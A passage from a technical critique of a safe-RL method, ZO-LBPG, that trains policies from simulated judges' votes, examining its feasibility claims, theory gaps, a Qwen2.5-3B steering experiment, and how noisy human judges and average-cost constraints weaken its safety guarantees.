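| ZPGPD-HF | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG closed about 60 per cent of the initial gap of 1.44 with low noise and 35 per cent with high noise, compared with 94 and 88 per cent for the baseline. At its optimum, the barrier with η = 0.05 accounts for at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 of the remaining gap. Most of the rest comes from cautious steps based on uncertain gradients. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the low-noise gap to 0.48, while using independent seeds within each pair raised it to 0.65. Neither change caused a violation.

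Shared seeds improved the baseline's gradient estimates, but 64.1 per cent of its policies were still infeasible because its multipliers continued to oscillate. Its average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts.

Chen and colleagues gave the baseline independent directions, so the comparison does not test the effect of a shared direction. They tried four combinations of step sizes and chose the one whose average margin came closest to zero. With each combination, between 33 and 83 per cent of the policies were infeasible. They did not try a primal-dual method with stricter thresholds. Raising each threshold by 0.2 would have prevented even the worst low-noise violation if the oscillations had stayed the same size, and the resulting reduction in the policy's return would have been a fairer measure of the barrier's benefit.

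The theorem does not cover these runs. The general formulas give a smoothness constant of 89 and a Lipschitz constant of 17, but the experiment used 0.5 for both. The smoothness constant it used was five times the largest curvature measured along the runs, but a user in an unknown environment could not know this curvature beforehand. If the rate ℓ in the extended MFCQ is half of L, the sample-size proof sets μ to about 6 × 10⁻¹³, while the experiment allowed values up to 0.5. The confidence widths came from the observed scatter and left out the systematic error of small panels. The failure probability was 0.05 per update, which sums to 100 over 2,000 updates, so the theorem would give no guarantee for a whole run even with valid constants.

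### Eight parameters in a language model

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about three billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze these parameters and trained eight new ones, two at each of four places in the network. One parameter in each pair shifts the model's internal activations along a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers, and the other shifts them along a direction that separates more helpful from less helpful answers. They computed these directions in advance from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and rated answers. Helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed when the directions came from the network's own weights instead. Training started from a safe point, with the safety parameters at 0.5 and the helpfulness parameters at zero.

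The existing Beaver-7B reward and cost models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 5. The training methods received only the votes of 256 simulated judges per question, not these scores. The harmlessness threshold was 2.25, and the initial margin was 0.89. Each method ran for 300 updates with three seeds, and one additional run ignored harmlessness.

| Method | Infeasible updated policies | Worst estimated margin | Final helpfulness |
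|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG achieved about 64 per cent of the baseline's gain. Some of the baseline's advantage came from infeasible policies, and its feasible policies averaged 2.86 for helpfulness. ZO-LBPG's margin settled near 0.17, roughly one confidence width from the limit.

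The margins in the table are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05, so the value of 0.025 is not clearly above zero. It is not evidence that a policy came close to the limit either, because even if the true margin had stayed at 0.17, the lowest of several hundred estimates would have been around 0.02 by chance. For the baseline, 31.3 per cent of policies were below the limit by more than two standard errors, so noise cannot explain its violations.

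The evidence that the perturbed copies were feasible is weaker. Each copy wrote a single answer, so the experimenters could check only the average margin of all 512 copies in an update, and an infeasible copy could go unnoticed. Three runs without a violation are also compatible with a failure probability of up to 63 per cent per run at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The experiment optimised only eight parameters, but it would be unaffordable with real people. Each update used 1,024 absolute questions and 1,024 pairwise ones, with 256 judgments per question, so a run needed about 157 million judgments. At 30 seconds per judgment, that would take 1.3 million hours.

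### Real judges and single harmful answers

The simulated judges followed exactly the link function that the method inverts, and Liu and colleagues also used simulated judges to test ZPGPD-HF. Real judges get tired, misread answers and share prejudices. Suppose 90 per cent of a policy's episodes are 0.5 above the threshold and the other 10 per cent are 6 below it. The true margin is −0.15, so the policy is infeasible. If one judgment in ten is a coin toss, about 5 per cent of judges call the very harmful episodes harmless, and the inverted link places them only 2.9 below the threshold. The estimated margin becomes +0.11, so the policy appears feasible. As with a biased sensor, averaging more judgments does not correct this error. A user would have to measure the link on episodes of known harmfulness, and nobody has such a scale for human values.

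Even with a correct link, the constraint limits only average harmlessness, like any CMDP constraint on an expected cost. On the scale from 0 to 5 with a threshold of 2.25, up to 55 per cent of a feasible policy's answers could have the worst possible score if the rest were perfectly harmless. The language-model experiment had no infeasible policies, but how often individual answers were harmful cannot be inferred from that result and was not reported.

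Scoring each answer 1 if harmless and 0 if harmful would limit the share of harmful answers, much as counting visits to unsafe states does. But with a threshold of 0.99, the margin above it can never exceed 0.01, and the method has to measure it more precisely than that. Even with error-free verdicts, estimating the margin near the limit to within 0.005 (2.5 standard errors) takes about 2,500 answers per update. With a limit of one harmful answer in 10,000, the same relative precision would take about 250,000.
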